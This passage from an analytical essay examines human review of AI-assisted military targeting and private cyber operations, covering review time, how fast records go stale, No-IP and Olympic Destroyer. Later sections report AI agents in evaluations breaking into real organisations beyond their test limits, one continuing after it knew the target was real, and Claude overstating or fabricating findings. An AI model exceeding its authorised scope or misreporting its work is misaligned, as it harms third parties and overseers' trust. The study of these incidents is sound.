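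The board doesn't guarantee that an officer will spend any particular amount of time on a card. An officer can spend an hour or a few seconds, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender, though Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. Wood and Rebera (2026) treat human judgement as a finite resource in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. If they are right, the officer's eightieth card of the day will get less judgement than the first, however long the shift.

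The software's permissions can restrict approval to certain people, but a lawyer or an operations officer with permission may still not know how to read a satellite photo. Skill seems to matter. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for people who got none right.

The screen is a poor place to find an independent source, because everything on it arrived through the same software. If the officer asks Maven's language model for a second opinion, the model may well read the same outdated record. It may also be too agreeable. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such systems may tell operators what they want to hear, for example by playing down the expected harm to civilians. For an independent view, the officer would have to call an imagery analyst at another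 agency.

An officer's command determines whether the officer can reject a target without a penalty, and no software setting can ensure this. An officer may have to explain an attack on friendly troops after rejecting a real launcher, but may never hear again about a furniture workshop approved by mistake. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* describes a related worry that soldiers will take less care to prevent mistakes if they can blame a machine for them.

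The approval screen provides part of the evidence, and whether reviewers get the rest depends on the people who run the headquarters. They could supply everything that is missing, or they could use the same screen to collect signatures without a real review.

### "Accept, accept, accept"

One soldier's experience suggests what poor human review might feel like. GZERO Media relays Manson's account of an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little idea of why the software had flagged them.

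This is one man's testimony, reported secondhand, and it gives no number of targets or mistakes. If nearly all the suggestions were good, he was right to click "accept" nearly every time. He may also have been accepting candidates that other people would review before any strike.

The most useful detail is that he couldn't see the reasons. A record of clicks doesn't show whether a targeter looked at the evidence before accepting a suggestion. His growing trust also fits the earlier research on accurate automation, although one person's change of mind could have many causes.

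### The case for keeping faith in reviewers

Defenders of the present arrangement can point out that reviewers also reject good advice. The evidence for this is stronger from the physicians than from the cadets. When the physicians had been wrong and the model was right, they failed to adopt its answer in more than a third of cases. A campaign to make officers more suspicious of software could therefore lead to deaths, for example if a reviewer dismisses a correct warning that a building is a school.

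How much people rely on the machine also depends on the information they get. The Israeli participants became less wary when they had more detail, and the students in the study by Jones and colleagues became more discerning when they learned the right answers. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most effective designs push people to check a recommendation for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely.

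Wood and Rebera argue that well-trained people can use a system responsibly without fully understanding it. They imagine security staff whose software flags an unarmed person as a threat. Someone looks at the video, sees no weapon and takes no action. The check works because the mistake is visible in the video. At the shed, even an excellent officer would see only a roof without more evidence.

Reviewers who work without machines also have biases. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who did well in practice were more resistant to AI advice. But advice from a well-trained human analyst led people to change their answers about 24 percent of the time, whatever their skill. The Israeli participants' greater trust in human intelligence officers would be a weakness if those officers were wrong. According to a reader's comment at Schneier on Security that summarises the paper's tables, vengeful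 feelings towards the enemy also made participants more likely to approve a strike. Software doesn't have these feelings, but it may learn from the past decisions of people who did.

### From the laboratory to a war

Applying any of these percentages to Maven would be a mistake. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of military AI often don't apply to another. The same is true of reassuring results, since recognising an aircraft's tail is a different task from judging whether an old database record is still correct.

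Most of the differences suggest reviewers would do worse in war. In the aircraft and medical experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an officer at an approval screen sees the proposed target first and may never form a separate opinion. The West Point error rates also come only from rounds in which participants could verify the answer by looking. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds, which are the closest match to the shed, because one feature was completely hidden and nobody could check the advice.

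Wrong advice was also common in the laboratory. In the aircraft task, the researchers decided at random whether each recommendation would be right. If only one real package in 100 is wrong, a reviewer will see long runs of good ones, and people tend to stop checking when that happens. The Australian videos lasted about 20 seconds each, so nobody was tired, and some cadets complained about the lack of urgency.

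Other differences could make real reviewers better. Career targeteers have more experience than cadets, and they know that people may die if they are wrong. The Israeli participants were most wary of the software when the expected damage was high, so real stakes might make reviewers more careful. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat their experiment with sergeants and mid-career officers, who could be either more or less prone to these biases.

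Errors of omission remain almost untested. In the aircraft task, participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answer. Some of the Australian videos had no labels, but the researchers had told the cadets to expect that, so the cadets had no reason to treat a missing label as a sign of safety. To study the mistake that some staff may have made before the Minab strike, researchers would have to give working targeteers a system that usually warns them about old records, then leave out the warning for a few of them. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

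## How much time is left between a mistake and the damage?

A reviewer who gets no warning about an old record may still learn the truth by accident, for example if a colleague back from leave mentions that the shed is now a furniture workshop. This only helps if it happens before the strike, so a lot depends on how long a wrong package exists before somebody acts on it.

### Production, review and execution

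Production turns intelligence into a candidate target. Review runs from vetting to the commander's approval, and execution runs from the order to the explosion. A mistake can predate all three stages, as in Minab, where the record had been wrong for years, or it can be only minutes old, as when a model has just misread an image.

Automation has shortened production. The Los Angeles Times reported that before the attack on Iran, staff did in minutes much of the list-making that had once taken hours. Part of the time saved comes from not having to transfer data manually. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in a March 2026 presentation quoted by CSIS that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

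Execution can be faster too, at least when a weapon is already in range. In the early months of the war in Ukraine, Ukrainian forces sometimes acted within seconds of American staff finding something, according to Bateman and Manson. But software doesn't make the weapon fly faster, and a subsonic cruise missile still needs about an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres. A cyber operation can do damage almost as soon as someone gives the command.

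The military has published no figure for how long review takes. Software can bring evidence to a reviewer sooner, but the reviewer still reads it at the same speed. Review mostly gets shorter because more packages reach the same people or leaders set an earlier date for the attack. Air staffs were still planning strikes on a 72-hour cycle in 2026, so a list produced in minutes could in principle leave most of that time for checking.

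Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying that AI tools had cut processes from hours or days to seconds and let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". He didn't specify which processes. A search through ten thousand reports could easily take seconds, but a lawyer couldn't assess proportionality that quickly. Mysyshyn, the Ukrainian researcher who testified to the congressional commission in September, said AI had compressed decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, according to Oliverio. Neither statement includes the time from first detection to impact, which is what matters for catching a mistake.

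### How many targets a day?

The best-known figures for Maven's output rise from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and then to as many as 5,000 after the software gained language models. The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* attributes them to an official and describes them as targets hit. GZERO Media, citing Manson, describes the two higher figures as targets the system could process. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* says Maven can "nominate", or propose, up to 1,000 targets. The difference matters because a staff could receive 5,000 proposals and reject 4,900.

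| Origin of the figure | Targets a day | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| XVIII Airborne Corps, Ukraine, 2022 | 70 on some days, 267 at most | Proposed to Ukrainian forces |
| Unnamed official | Under 100, then 1,000, then up to 5,000 | Hit, as worded |
| Manson | 1,000, then 5,000 | Processed |
| Central Command, first day of the war with Iran | More than 1,000 | Struck |
| Central Command, average to early April 2026 | About 300 | Struck |

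Figures from the war with Iran suggest that the 5,000 a day can't be strikes. Manson told Hendrix in early April that Central Command had reported more than 12,000 targets hit since 28 February, an average of about 300 a day.

The starting figure of "under 100" has a similar problem. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 strikes a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but The Verge describes that day as nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003. If that compares numbers of targets, US forces hit more than 500 in a day 14 years before Project Maven began. "Under 100" may be how many targets one staff could develop from fresh intelligence, but it is not a limit on how many the US military could strike.

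An unnamed NGA official described tenfold and fivefold gains to Manson. These match the increases from 100 to 1,000 and from 1,000 to 5,000, so they are probably the same estimate in another form and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

It is uncertain how much Maven contributed to the pace of strikes in Iran. Central Command credits AI with speeding up the work, but Manson told Hendrix that the number of strikes "doesn't have to be because of AI". Planners can collect targets for years and attack them all on one morning if they have enough aircraft and missiles.

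The figures from Ukraine are smaller but better defined. Kraus reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps passed on "points of interest", which typically gave an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise position. The name was a euphemism, meant to avoid the impression that the United States was choosing Russian targets. Ukrainian forces still had to review the 267 points passed on during the busiest day and decide which to attack.

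### A time budget for reviewers

Real staffing numbers are not public, but suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers who each work a 12-hour shift. Together they have 14,400 minutes a day to divide among the targets.

| Targets a day | Minutes per target |
|---|---|
| 100 | 144 |
| 300 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 |

With 144 minutes, a reviewer could read the sources behind the shed's folder, compare satellite images from several years, and call another agency. With 14 minutes, the reviewer might open the attachments and look at the newest image. With under three minutes, the reviewer could read the card and check that every box is filled in.

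These figures are probably too high, because they don't subtract time for meals, meetings and handovers, and they are based on only one reviewer per target. If two people have to check every target separately, the figures halve. To give each of 5,000 targets the full 144 minutes, the headquarters would need 1,000 reviewers.

A sensible command with a small staff would spend more time on the less obvious targets. At 1,000 targets a day, reviewers could spend two minutes on each of 900 obvious ones, such as tanks in a column, and would then have 126 minutes for each of the other 100. At 5,000 a day this works less well, because even if the same staff spent only one minute on each of 4,500 obvious targets, they would have about 20 minutes for each of the other 500.

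It is hard to decide which targets are obvious. The shed has a complete folder, a plausible description and no match on the no-strike list, so it could easily be classed as obvious along with the tanks.

### What a delay is worth

Corrections can also come from outside the review, as with the colleague who mentions the furniture. Suppose evidence against a wrong target turns up at random, on average once every 48 hours. The chance that at least one piece arrives within T hours is then 1 − e^(−T/48).

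| Time before the strike | Chance that correcting evidence turns up |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.3% |
| 2 hours | 4% |
| 24 hours | 39% |
| 48 hours | 63% |
| 10 days | 99% |

The 48-hour average is invented, so only the general pattern of the result matters. Most of the protection is gone once the interval falls to two hours, and cutting it to ten minutes loses only another four percentage points. Shortening the interval further therefore does little additional harm at a command that has already given up two days of waiting, but could do a lot at one that still has them.

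Losing time to catch mistakes does more harm when there are more targets. If 1 percent of 100 targets are wrong and there are 48 hours before the strikes, an average of 0.37 wrong targets will go uncaught. With 1,000 targets, the same error rate and two hours, the average is 9.6. The number of targets rises tenfold, but the number of uncaught mistakes rises about 26-fold because there is less time to find them.

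The model's main weakness is its assumption that correcting evidence arrives at a steady rate. An error that nobody is looking for can remain after any delay. If evidence arrived every 48 hours on average, the chance of a mistake going uncorrected for a month would be less than one in a million, yet the mistake in the Minab record went uncorrected for years. If half of all wrong packages contain errors that nobody will ever come across, a 48-hour wait would catch about 32 percent of the mistakes instead of 63 percent, and no wait would catch more than half.

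The evidence also has to reach someone who can stop the strike. One officer doubted the Belgrade target beforehand, and in the model that would count as a success even though the bombing went ahead.

Searching for the evidence is far more likely to catch a mistake than waiting for it to turn up. If a deliberate search finds the evidence in an hour on average, a two-hour interval gives an 86 percent chance of catching the mistake, compared with 4 percent if nobody searches. Ten minutes of searching gives a 15 percent chance, so a fast process that includes a real search can be safer than a slow one in which the file sits in a queue.

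Software could make such searches practical. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. A program that compares each new picture of a site with the old ones could find the timber in the shed's yard within minutes, provided somebody has set it to look for timber as well as launchers.

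### A vehicle in Barisha

In the 2019 Barisha raid, American forces attacked Barakat's vehicle and killed his two friends. The time between the mistake and the damage was about as short as it can be. Shabibi writes that when Maven detected the vehicle, most American surveillance was focused on the Islamic State leader's compound, about 300 metres away.

No public account gives the time between the detection and the attack. But a car at 30 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in 36 seconds, so a commander who feared its occupants would attack his troops could not have waited long. Production, review and execution were finished before anyone could have learned that the men had been working at an olive press.

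The software may not have rushed anyone. Without the detection, the friends might have driven through the village unnoticed, or a helicopter crew might have spotted them a little later and fired anyway.

A longer review was hardly possible during the raid. Anything that might have saved the men had to happen beforehand, such as deciding how much evidence of a threat a commander needs before attacking an unknown vehicle, or finding out who normally uses the road at that hour.

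### A ship with the wrong cargo

There was more time between the mistake and the potential damage in the reported near-boarding of a Chinese ship during the war with Iran. The original account is Lillis and Cohen's (2026) CNN investigation, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to its sources, an intelligence report that circulated across the military in the spring claimed that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

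The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retells CNN's account of how the mistake happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on classified intercepts and public information, and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into an intelligence report, then sent the report out.

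According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials took a closer look at the intelligence. They found that a chatbot had helped to produce it and had got the cargo wrong. They stopped the operation before anyone boarded the ship.

All the evidence for this comes from unnamed people. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* cites four who said the military had moved to intercept the ship, two who said armed personnel were preparing to board and two who said aircraft were airborne. One source called the report "entirely false", but CNN couldn't establish what the cargo was. The Pentagon did not respond. CNN also couldn't determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product,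 and nothing in these accounts connects it to Maven.

If the account is right, execution was the slow part of the process. A chatbot can answer in seconds, but aircraft and a boarding party take hours to assemble and reach a ship. Those hours gave officials time to catch the mistake, but someone still had to go back to the evidence. Why they did so isn't public. Perhaps the prospect of a clash with China made someone careful, but nobody would have that reason to reread the file on a provincial shed.

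The Maritime Executive notes that the report was formatted like any other, so commanders could not tell from its appearance that it contained a chatbot's guess rather than a finding several analysts had argued over. A note that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have prompted the closer look days earlier, or at least before the aircraft took off.

A boarding also allows a last check that a missile strike does not, because the boarding party can open the containers. The Americans might have discovered the mistake only after a fight with the crew or a crisis with Beijing, but they would have discovered it before destroying the ship.

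### The case for speed

Delay can also lead to deaths, most clearly when a launcher drives out of a tunnel, fires and leaves. Suppose such launchers stay in place for 30 minutes on average and leave at random times. After a ten-minute delay, 72 percent would still be there, and after two hours, only 2 percent. On the earlier assumptions, a commander who simply waited two hours would miss almost every launcher and have only a 4 percent chance of learning about a mistake.

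The launchers that got away could fire at a city or at the commander's own troops. Pentagon planners wanted the first strikes on Iran to paralyse its forces before they could respond, and Cooper made the same argument when he spoke of deciding faster than the enemy can react. American officers expect speed to matter even more against China. According to Kraus, General Chris Donahue, who commanded the XVIII Airborne Corps during its work for Ukraine, told Manson that adversaries would force the United States to automate.

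If an attacker had been in the car in Barisha, the detection that led to the deaths of two farm workers would have saved American soldiers. The commander had to act without knowing who was in the car.

None of this applies to the shed, because a workshop that has stood in the same place for years will still be there in two days. Using those days for more checks does little harm unless the repairs done there are about to affect the fighting. Commanders sometimes have good reason to strike many fixed sites at once, since the enemy will empty the rest after the first explosion. But they usually choose the day, so they can start checking earlier.

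Supporters also argue that faster production leaves more time for verification. They have a good case in principle. If staff used to spend only 3 percent of their time on analysis, as Cukor estimated, and software halved the time they spent collecting data, they would have 51.5 percent of their time free for analysis, about 17 times as much as before.

But the benefit disappears if the number of targets grows faster than the time available for analysis. With ten times as many targets, each would get 1.7 times as much analysis as before. With 50 times as many, as in the rise from 100 to 5,000, each would get about a third as much as before. Even if software did all of the collecting, analysts would have only 33 times as much time for analysis, so each target would still get a third less than it did before Maven. Other percentages would change this limit, but there would still be one.

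### Where the saved time went

There is little sign that the US military used the time it saved to check targets before the war with Iran. Central Command used the faster production to make the first day of attacks larger, although the order to attack on that scale left less time to finalise targets. It also kept its civilian harm adviser out of the planning. These choices show that leaders put the number of targets ahead of checking when they could choose between them. They don't prove that reviewers had less time for each target than in earlier wars, because nobody has published that figure for any war.

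GZERO Media reports that Manson similarly says the decisions leading up to a commander's approval now move so fast that the ability to cross-check them is quietly eroding. Her evidence is mostly interviews, which can reveal a habit but not how common it is.

Some of CNN's sources described the same pressure in intelligence work. Officials said AI was pushing analysts to produce faster, and several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one said, as quoted in Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. If managers respond to faster tools by expecting more reports, analysts won't have the spare hour they might have used to check the manifest themselves.

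The best counterevidence dates from after the Minab strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Palantir's new function for disqualifying targets has already caught some anomalies. This kind of active search could make a short interval much safer, but there is no public count of the anomalies the function caught or the wrong targets it missed.

Spare time also helps little without people who know how to check targets. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's first director, described targeting as a moribund career field that had withered over two decades of counterterrorism. He recalls in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* that he could barely fill these jobs as early as 2017. He also says that a command has no excuse for not verifying its intelligence. Both can be true, since a command that lacks the people to check 1,000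 targets can choose to strike fewer.

The Pentagon could probably answer much of this question from data it already has. Investigators should be able to use the software's log of changes to work out how long the Minab card, and every other card from that week, waited for approval. They couldn't tell from the log whether anyone read the cards during that time, but if hundreds of cards went from "Sent for Approval" to execution within a few minutes, they could conclude that nobody had time to read them.

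## How does a wrong package do damage in cyberspace?

An internet address can pass to a stranger during two extra days of checking, whereas the same delay does little harm when the target is a shed, which will still be there. Companies in the August 2026 programme would mostly write packages about targets that can change hands this quickly, such as addresses, domain names, accounts and rented machines.

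A hosting company assigns an IP address to whoever rents the machine behind it and reassigns it when that customer leaves. Criminals often attack from machines they have rented under false names or broken into. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected Russian spies who took over systems at at least three companies that run hotel guest wifi. An investigator who traced that operation only to the last visible machine would have blamed one of those companies. Even if a machine does belong to the criminals, innocent customers may be renting space on it.

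### An address that changes hands

Suppose the gang that locked the county's computers has a server in a European data centre, and the package against it goes through these (invented) steps:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The company finds the gang's ransom page at the server's address |
| 4 | The company submits the package |
| 6 | The gang abandons the server |
| 9 | The hosting firm gives the address to a physiotherapy clinic, which keeps its appointments there |
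| 13 | The directors sign |
| 14 | The company wipes the machine at that address |

Everything in the package was true when the company submitted it. As in Minab, the mistake was an out-of-date record, but this one went out of date within days instead of years. The directors would have seen a recent date and probably found it reassuring. The company could have caught the change by checking for the ransom page again on day 14, which takes about a minute.

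Waiting allows more time for evidence against a wrong target to turn up, but correct packages that rely on addresses can become wrong in the meantime. If gangs keep a server for 30 days on average and leave at random times, 3 percent of packages will be out of date after one day, 35 percent after 13 days and 95 percent after 90. The 30-day average is a guess, but outdated packages are a real problem if telling criminals from state actors takes months, as the CSIS analysts expect.

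Consulting other agencies also takes time. At a webinar summarised in IST's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), the policy specialist Nick Leiserson said he wanted both more operations and protection for the government's own cases, but couldn't see how the programme would deliver both.

### Microsoft and the No-IP domains

In 2014 Microsoft tried to cut criminals off from a service run by the American company No-IP, and cut off a far larger number of ordinary users. Many home internet connections change address from time to time. No-IP gives its customers a fixed name, or hostname, that follows the changing address, so that they can reach a home computer or security camera from elsewhere. Criminals use these hostnames too. The security firm OpenDNS estimated that about 4 percent of such names were malicious (Lemos, 2014, *No-IP Domain System Users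 Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*). Many customers' hostnames sit under one domain that No-IP owns, so criminals and ordinary users can share a domain without knowing it.

Richard Boscovich, a Microsoft lawyer, said at the time that the company had detected two related families of malware more than 7.4 million times in a year, and believed that No-IP had done too little about criminals who used its service to spread them. A federal court in Nevada heard only Microsoft's side and granted its request on 26 June. Four days later Microsoft took control of 23 domains. It planned to divert the traffic for a list of bad hostnames and let all other traffic through.

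The list had more than 18,400 hostnames, but No-IP told Krebs on Security (2014) that only a little over 2,000 were still active on the morning of the seizure, so roughly nine in ten entries may have been out of date. The outage hit bystanders because Microsoft's system failed to pass on harmless traffic, which would have happened even with a perfect list. No-IP blamed the failure on the volume of traffic, and Microsoft blamed a "technical error".

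No-IP (2014) later said the outage had cut off nearly 5 million hostnames and 1.8 million innocent customers. By that count, the hostnames on Microsoft's list made up about 0.4 percent of those Microsoft disrupted. Microsoft admitted the outage but gave no figures. One customer used the service to watch over his ageing father through security cameras. Another, a student, had just published an app, which stopped working and got bad reviews.

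Microsoft began returning the domains after two days, No-IP had all of them back by 3 July, and the last users could connect again by about 4 July. The recovery was quick partly because No-IP saw at once which domains it had lost, and the court order named the company that had taken them. The physiotherapy clinic would have only an empty server, with nothing to show whom to complain to.

Microsoft had accused No-IP of helping to infect millions of computers, but in the settlement that followed it accepted that the company had not knowingly been involved. No-IP complained in its *Update to Microsoft Takedown* that Microsoft never contacted it before the seizure. The digital rights group EFF praised Microsoft for reversing course so quickly but criticised how it had designed the lawsuit.

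The operation did hurt its intended targets. Microsoft disrupted about a quarter of the advanced hacking groups that the security company Kaspersky was tracking, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Seizure Of No-IP Domains Disrupted Criminals & Innocents Alike*. But Kaspersky's researchers, writing on Securelist (2014), expected such groups to rely more on hacked websites afterwards. If they were right, the next operation against those groups would be more likely to hit a victim's machine. DShield's *Microsoft No-IP Takedown* adds that someone could use Microsoft's reasoning against the large cloud services, which criminals also use and many businesses depend on.

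### The false clues in Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malware now known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, reported that the website went down, so visitors couldn't print tickets, and that reporters lost wifi.

Four days later Kaspersky's analysts found what looked like the signature of Lazarus, a North Korean state group. Most programs built with Microsoft's programming tools contain a hidden list of the components that went into them. SecurityWeek reported that the list in the file-erasing part of the malware was a 100 percent match with the one in earlier Lazarus malware, and that it appeared in no other files in Kaspersky's database. This match would look like excellent evidence on a standard form.

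The analysts thought it was too good to be true and didn't name a culprit. Securelist's *The devil's in the Rich header* explains how they confirmed their suspicion. The list described a program built with a much older version of Microsoft's tools than the code was, so someone must have copied the list from a Lazarus file. The analysts also found another version of the file-erasing program that still had its genuine list and was apparently made in a hurry on the day of the attack.

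Other clues suggested different attackers. One security firm found that 18.5 percent of the code matched a tool used by APT3, a group usually linked to China. Talos replied that the tool was based on software that anyone could download for free, and concluded that the malware alone could not identify the attacker.

Kaspersky published its proof of the forgery on 8 March, 27 days after the attack. The British government did not officially blame Russia until 19 October 2020, two years and eight months after the opening ceremony, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*. There is no sign that any government retaliated against North Korea in the meantime, but Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) warned that a wrong American attribution could have led to sanctions or war.

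Kaspersky's analysts handled attribution very well in this case, which complicates a criticism of the August programme. Jason Kikta, a security specialist on the IST webinar panel, called it "farcical" to think that companies could attribute attacks better than the NSA. Kaspersky is a company, but its analysts had access to an infected server at a hotel and several weeks to work, and they were not paid for each operation approved. Talos also noted that intelligence agencies might hold better evidence but would be reluctant to share it. A participating company may therefore have to write its package without the evidence that would settle who carried out the attack.

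Attackers can now imitate each other's habits more easily too. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had AI agents pose as five state-linked groups in simulated networks. In the ten experiments where the agents took over the network, 55 to 80 percent of the techniques they used matched the public profile of the group they were imitating. That range doesn't measure how often the agents would have fooled investigators, because many groups share techniques and investigators also have other evidence, such as payments and intercepted messages. But the result is a good reason to give less weight to a package that identifies a gang mainly by its habits. In its September report, Anthropic similarly warned that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

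### Mistakes that AI makes in this work

In the best-known example, described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's model Claude to target about 30 organisations. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, but it "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Some of the login details it reported obtaining didn't work, and some of the findings it labelled as important discoveries were publicly available information. Anthropic didn't publish an error rate.

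The group's members had to check what Claude told them, and in Anthropic's examples they spent between 2 and 20 minutes reviewing several hours of its work. That may be enough time to catch a false password, which fails as soon as someone tries it. A false claim about who owns a server is much harder to notice, because the command to wipe the server works even if it belongs to a clinic.

Models have improved a great deal since then, and in some of this work they now rarely invent things. In *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026), three recent models read 315 reports on hacking campaigns and listed the groups, software flaws and techniques involved. Only 3 to 34 percent of the entries were scored as correct. The scoring was harsh because the answer key included only each campaign's main items, and about 20 percent of the false positives were relevant items that the key left out. Another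 65.6 percent were real names from background passages, such as a group mentioned only for comparison. Only 1.2 percent of the false positives had no basis in the text.

A real name taken from the wrong paragraph could do more harm in a target package than an invented one. If the name is a real gang's, a reviewer who searches for it will find plenty of alarming material, whereas a search for an invented gang will turn up nothing.

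Qian also tested the effect of a single misleading sentence in the text. The sentence reversed 95.6 to 100 percent of the judgements the models had been confident about. A person who read only that text might well have believed the sentence too. The danger is greatest if the company's software reads public reports, because an attacker could plant such a sentence in one.

Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain can be harder to spot. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026) tests how well models extract signs of an attack from malicious scripts. Weaker models often copied examples from their own instructions, which a reviewer would notice quickly. The strongest models made fewer obvious errors, but their remaining errors were more plausible and needed closer checking.

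Asking several models is only a limited safeguard, because they can make the same mistake. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) examined 19 false alarms, each raised by at least four models. In 18 of them, the models had relied heavily on suggestive names, such as "clear_logs" for a routine task.

### AI agents that attacked the wrong organisation

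A shared name also led an AI agent to attack a real company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests in which Anthropic's models were supposed to break into fictional companies on a closed network. The test machines had internet access by mistake, and one fictional company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional target, found the real company and broke into its systems, including a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real but continued the attack.

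Anthropic found three such incidents, affecting three organisations, in 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one run in 23,500. This rate is a poor guide to operations under the August programme. The models had been told they had no internet access, and they ran without the usual safeguards. In one of the other incidents, a newer model stopped on its own once it identified its target as real.

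Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in July, although it had given its agents internet access on purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs, and some of these actions were aimed at real people and organisations. The institute found no resulting harm. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from the institute's technical report that shows an agent apparently mistaking an unrelated software project for part of its task.

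These were tests, and a participating company would presumably give its agents clearer limits. But similar errors could happen in a real operation, because a gang's name, a nickname or a domain can also belong to somebody else.

### When a gang counts as part of a state

The White House memorandum treats a foreign gang as independent of its government "unless clear intelligence exists establishing such connection". A gang is therefore eligible for targeting if no agency knows anything about its links to a state. In military vetting, by contrast, an agency that knows nothing about a target abstains, and its abstention doesn't count as agreement.

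This is awkward because some governments take care to leave no clear intelligence. Lawyers at Steptoe point out that Russia's use of criminal hackers depends on Russia being able to deny the connection. The presumption is therefore most likely to be wrong about the gangs whose links to a state are best hidden.

The programme might still target a gang that is clearly known to do half its work for an intelligence service, because such a gang is arguably neither an institutional part of a government nor "wholly operated" under its direction. The memorandum's text is narrower than CSIS's description of it as forbidding operations against state-associated groups. The CSIS analysts list many kinds of partial connection. Some gangs receive state money, others take orders or work under coercion, and hackers in China's state-linked circles commit crimes on the side. The scam compounds of Southeast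 Asia are thought to have at least the tacit approval of powerful people in Cambodia and Thailand.

There is a reasonable case for the presumption. Nobody can prove that a government has no connection with a gang, so the opposite rule could prevent the targeting of almost every criminal in a hostile country. The directors can also reject an eligible target. The memorandum requires their procedures to consider other US government interests, which should give the State Department a chance to object.

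If the presumption is wrong, though, the consequences could go well beyond one server. Suppose the gang also does jobs for its country's intelligence service and keeps the service's files on the machine. When the company wipes it, the service loses its files and finds signs of an American intruder. Washington could hardly dismiss this as the work of a private firm, because under the memorandum companies may act only on behalf of the US government and under its supervision. The retaliation that Steptoe's lawyers fear could also reach American infrastructure and businesses that had nothing to do with the operation.

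A surveillance operation could provoke the same reaction. The memorandum's definition includes collecting information for later attacks, and a government that discovers the intruder can't easily tell whether an attack will follow. The ban on "Critical Outcomes" may not prevent this, since a government might retaliate for something far less serious than deaths or a use of force.

### The duties to stop, minimise and notify

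Under the memorandum, a company that discovers it has gone beyond its approved limits must stop, carry out "minimization procedures" and immediately notify the National Coordination Center, which must tell the Justice Department. The memorandum doesn't define minimization. In American surveillance law, the word usually means limiting what the government keeps and shares about Americans, so the procedures may not include repairing any damage.

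The memorandum gives three examples of straying: unintentionally targeting a US person, a system in the United States, or a system that a US person controls. These are only examples, so unintentionally targeting an innocent foreign system could also count. Kikta observed at the IST webinar that these protections cover accidental but not deliberate targeting of Americans. Deliberate targeting needs Justice Department review beforehand.

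The duty to stop depends on discovery, so by the time it applies, the company has already touched something it shouldn't have. Discovery can take months. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dates from April 2026, but the company identified them only on 24 July, after it began looking for them. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had noticed nothing. At the AI Security Institute, the unauthorised activity began on 25 July. Staff received an alert three days later, on 28 July, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

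In the clinic's case, the duty might not apply at all. That could depend largely on how the directors worded their approval. If they approved an operation against a particular address, the company did exactly what they had approved. If they approved one against the gang's server, wherever it was, the company went beyond its limits when it wiped someone else's.

Another rule can take effect earlier, even before an approved operation starts. A company must notify the Center as soon as it reasonably believes that the operation may lead to a Critical Outcome. The rule doesn't expressly require the company to stop.

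### What can be undone

Some cyber damage is much easier to repair than a missile strike on the wrong building, which nobody can reverse. That is a reason to choose a cyber operation over a missile when either would work. How much the victim recovers depends on what the company did to the machine.

| Action against the wrong machine | What the owner can recover | What remains lost |
|---|---|---|
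| Redirecting a domain name | Normal service, often within days | Business lost during the outage |
| Copying private files | The files are still there | Privacy, since other copies may survive |
| Wiping data that has a separate backup | Most of the data | Recent changes and working time |
| Wiping data and its backups | Perhaps very little | Records that nobody can recreate |
| Disabling the controls of machinery | The software, and often the equipment | Any injury or physical damage |

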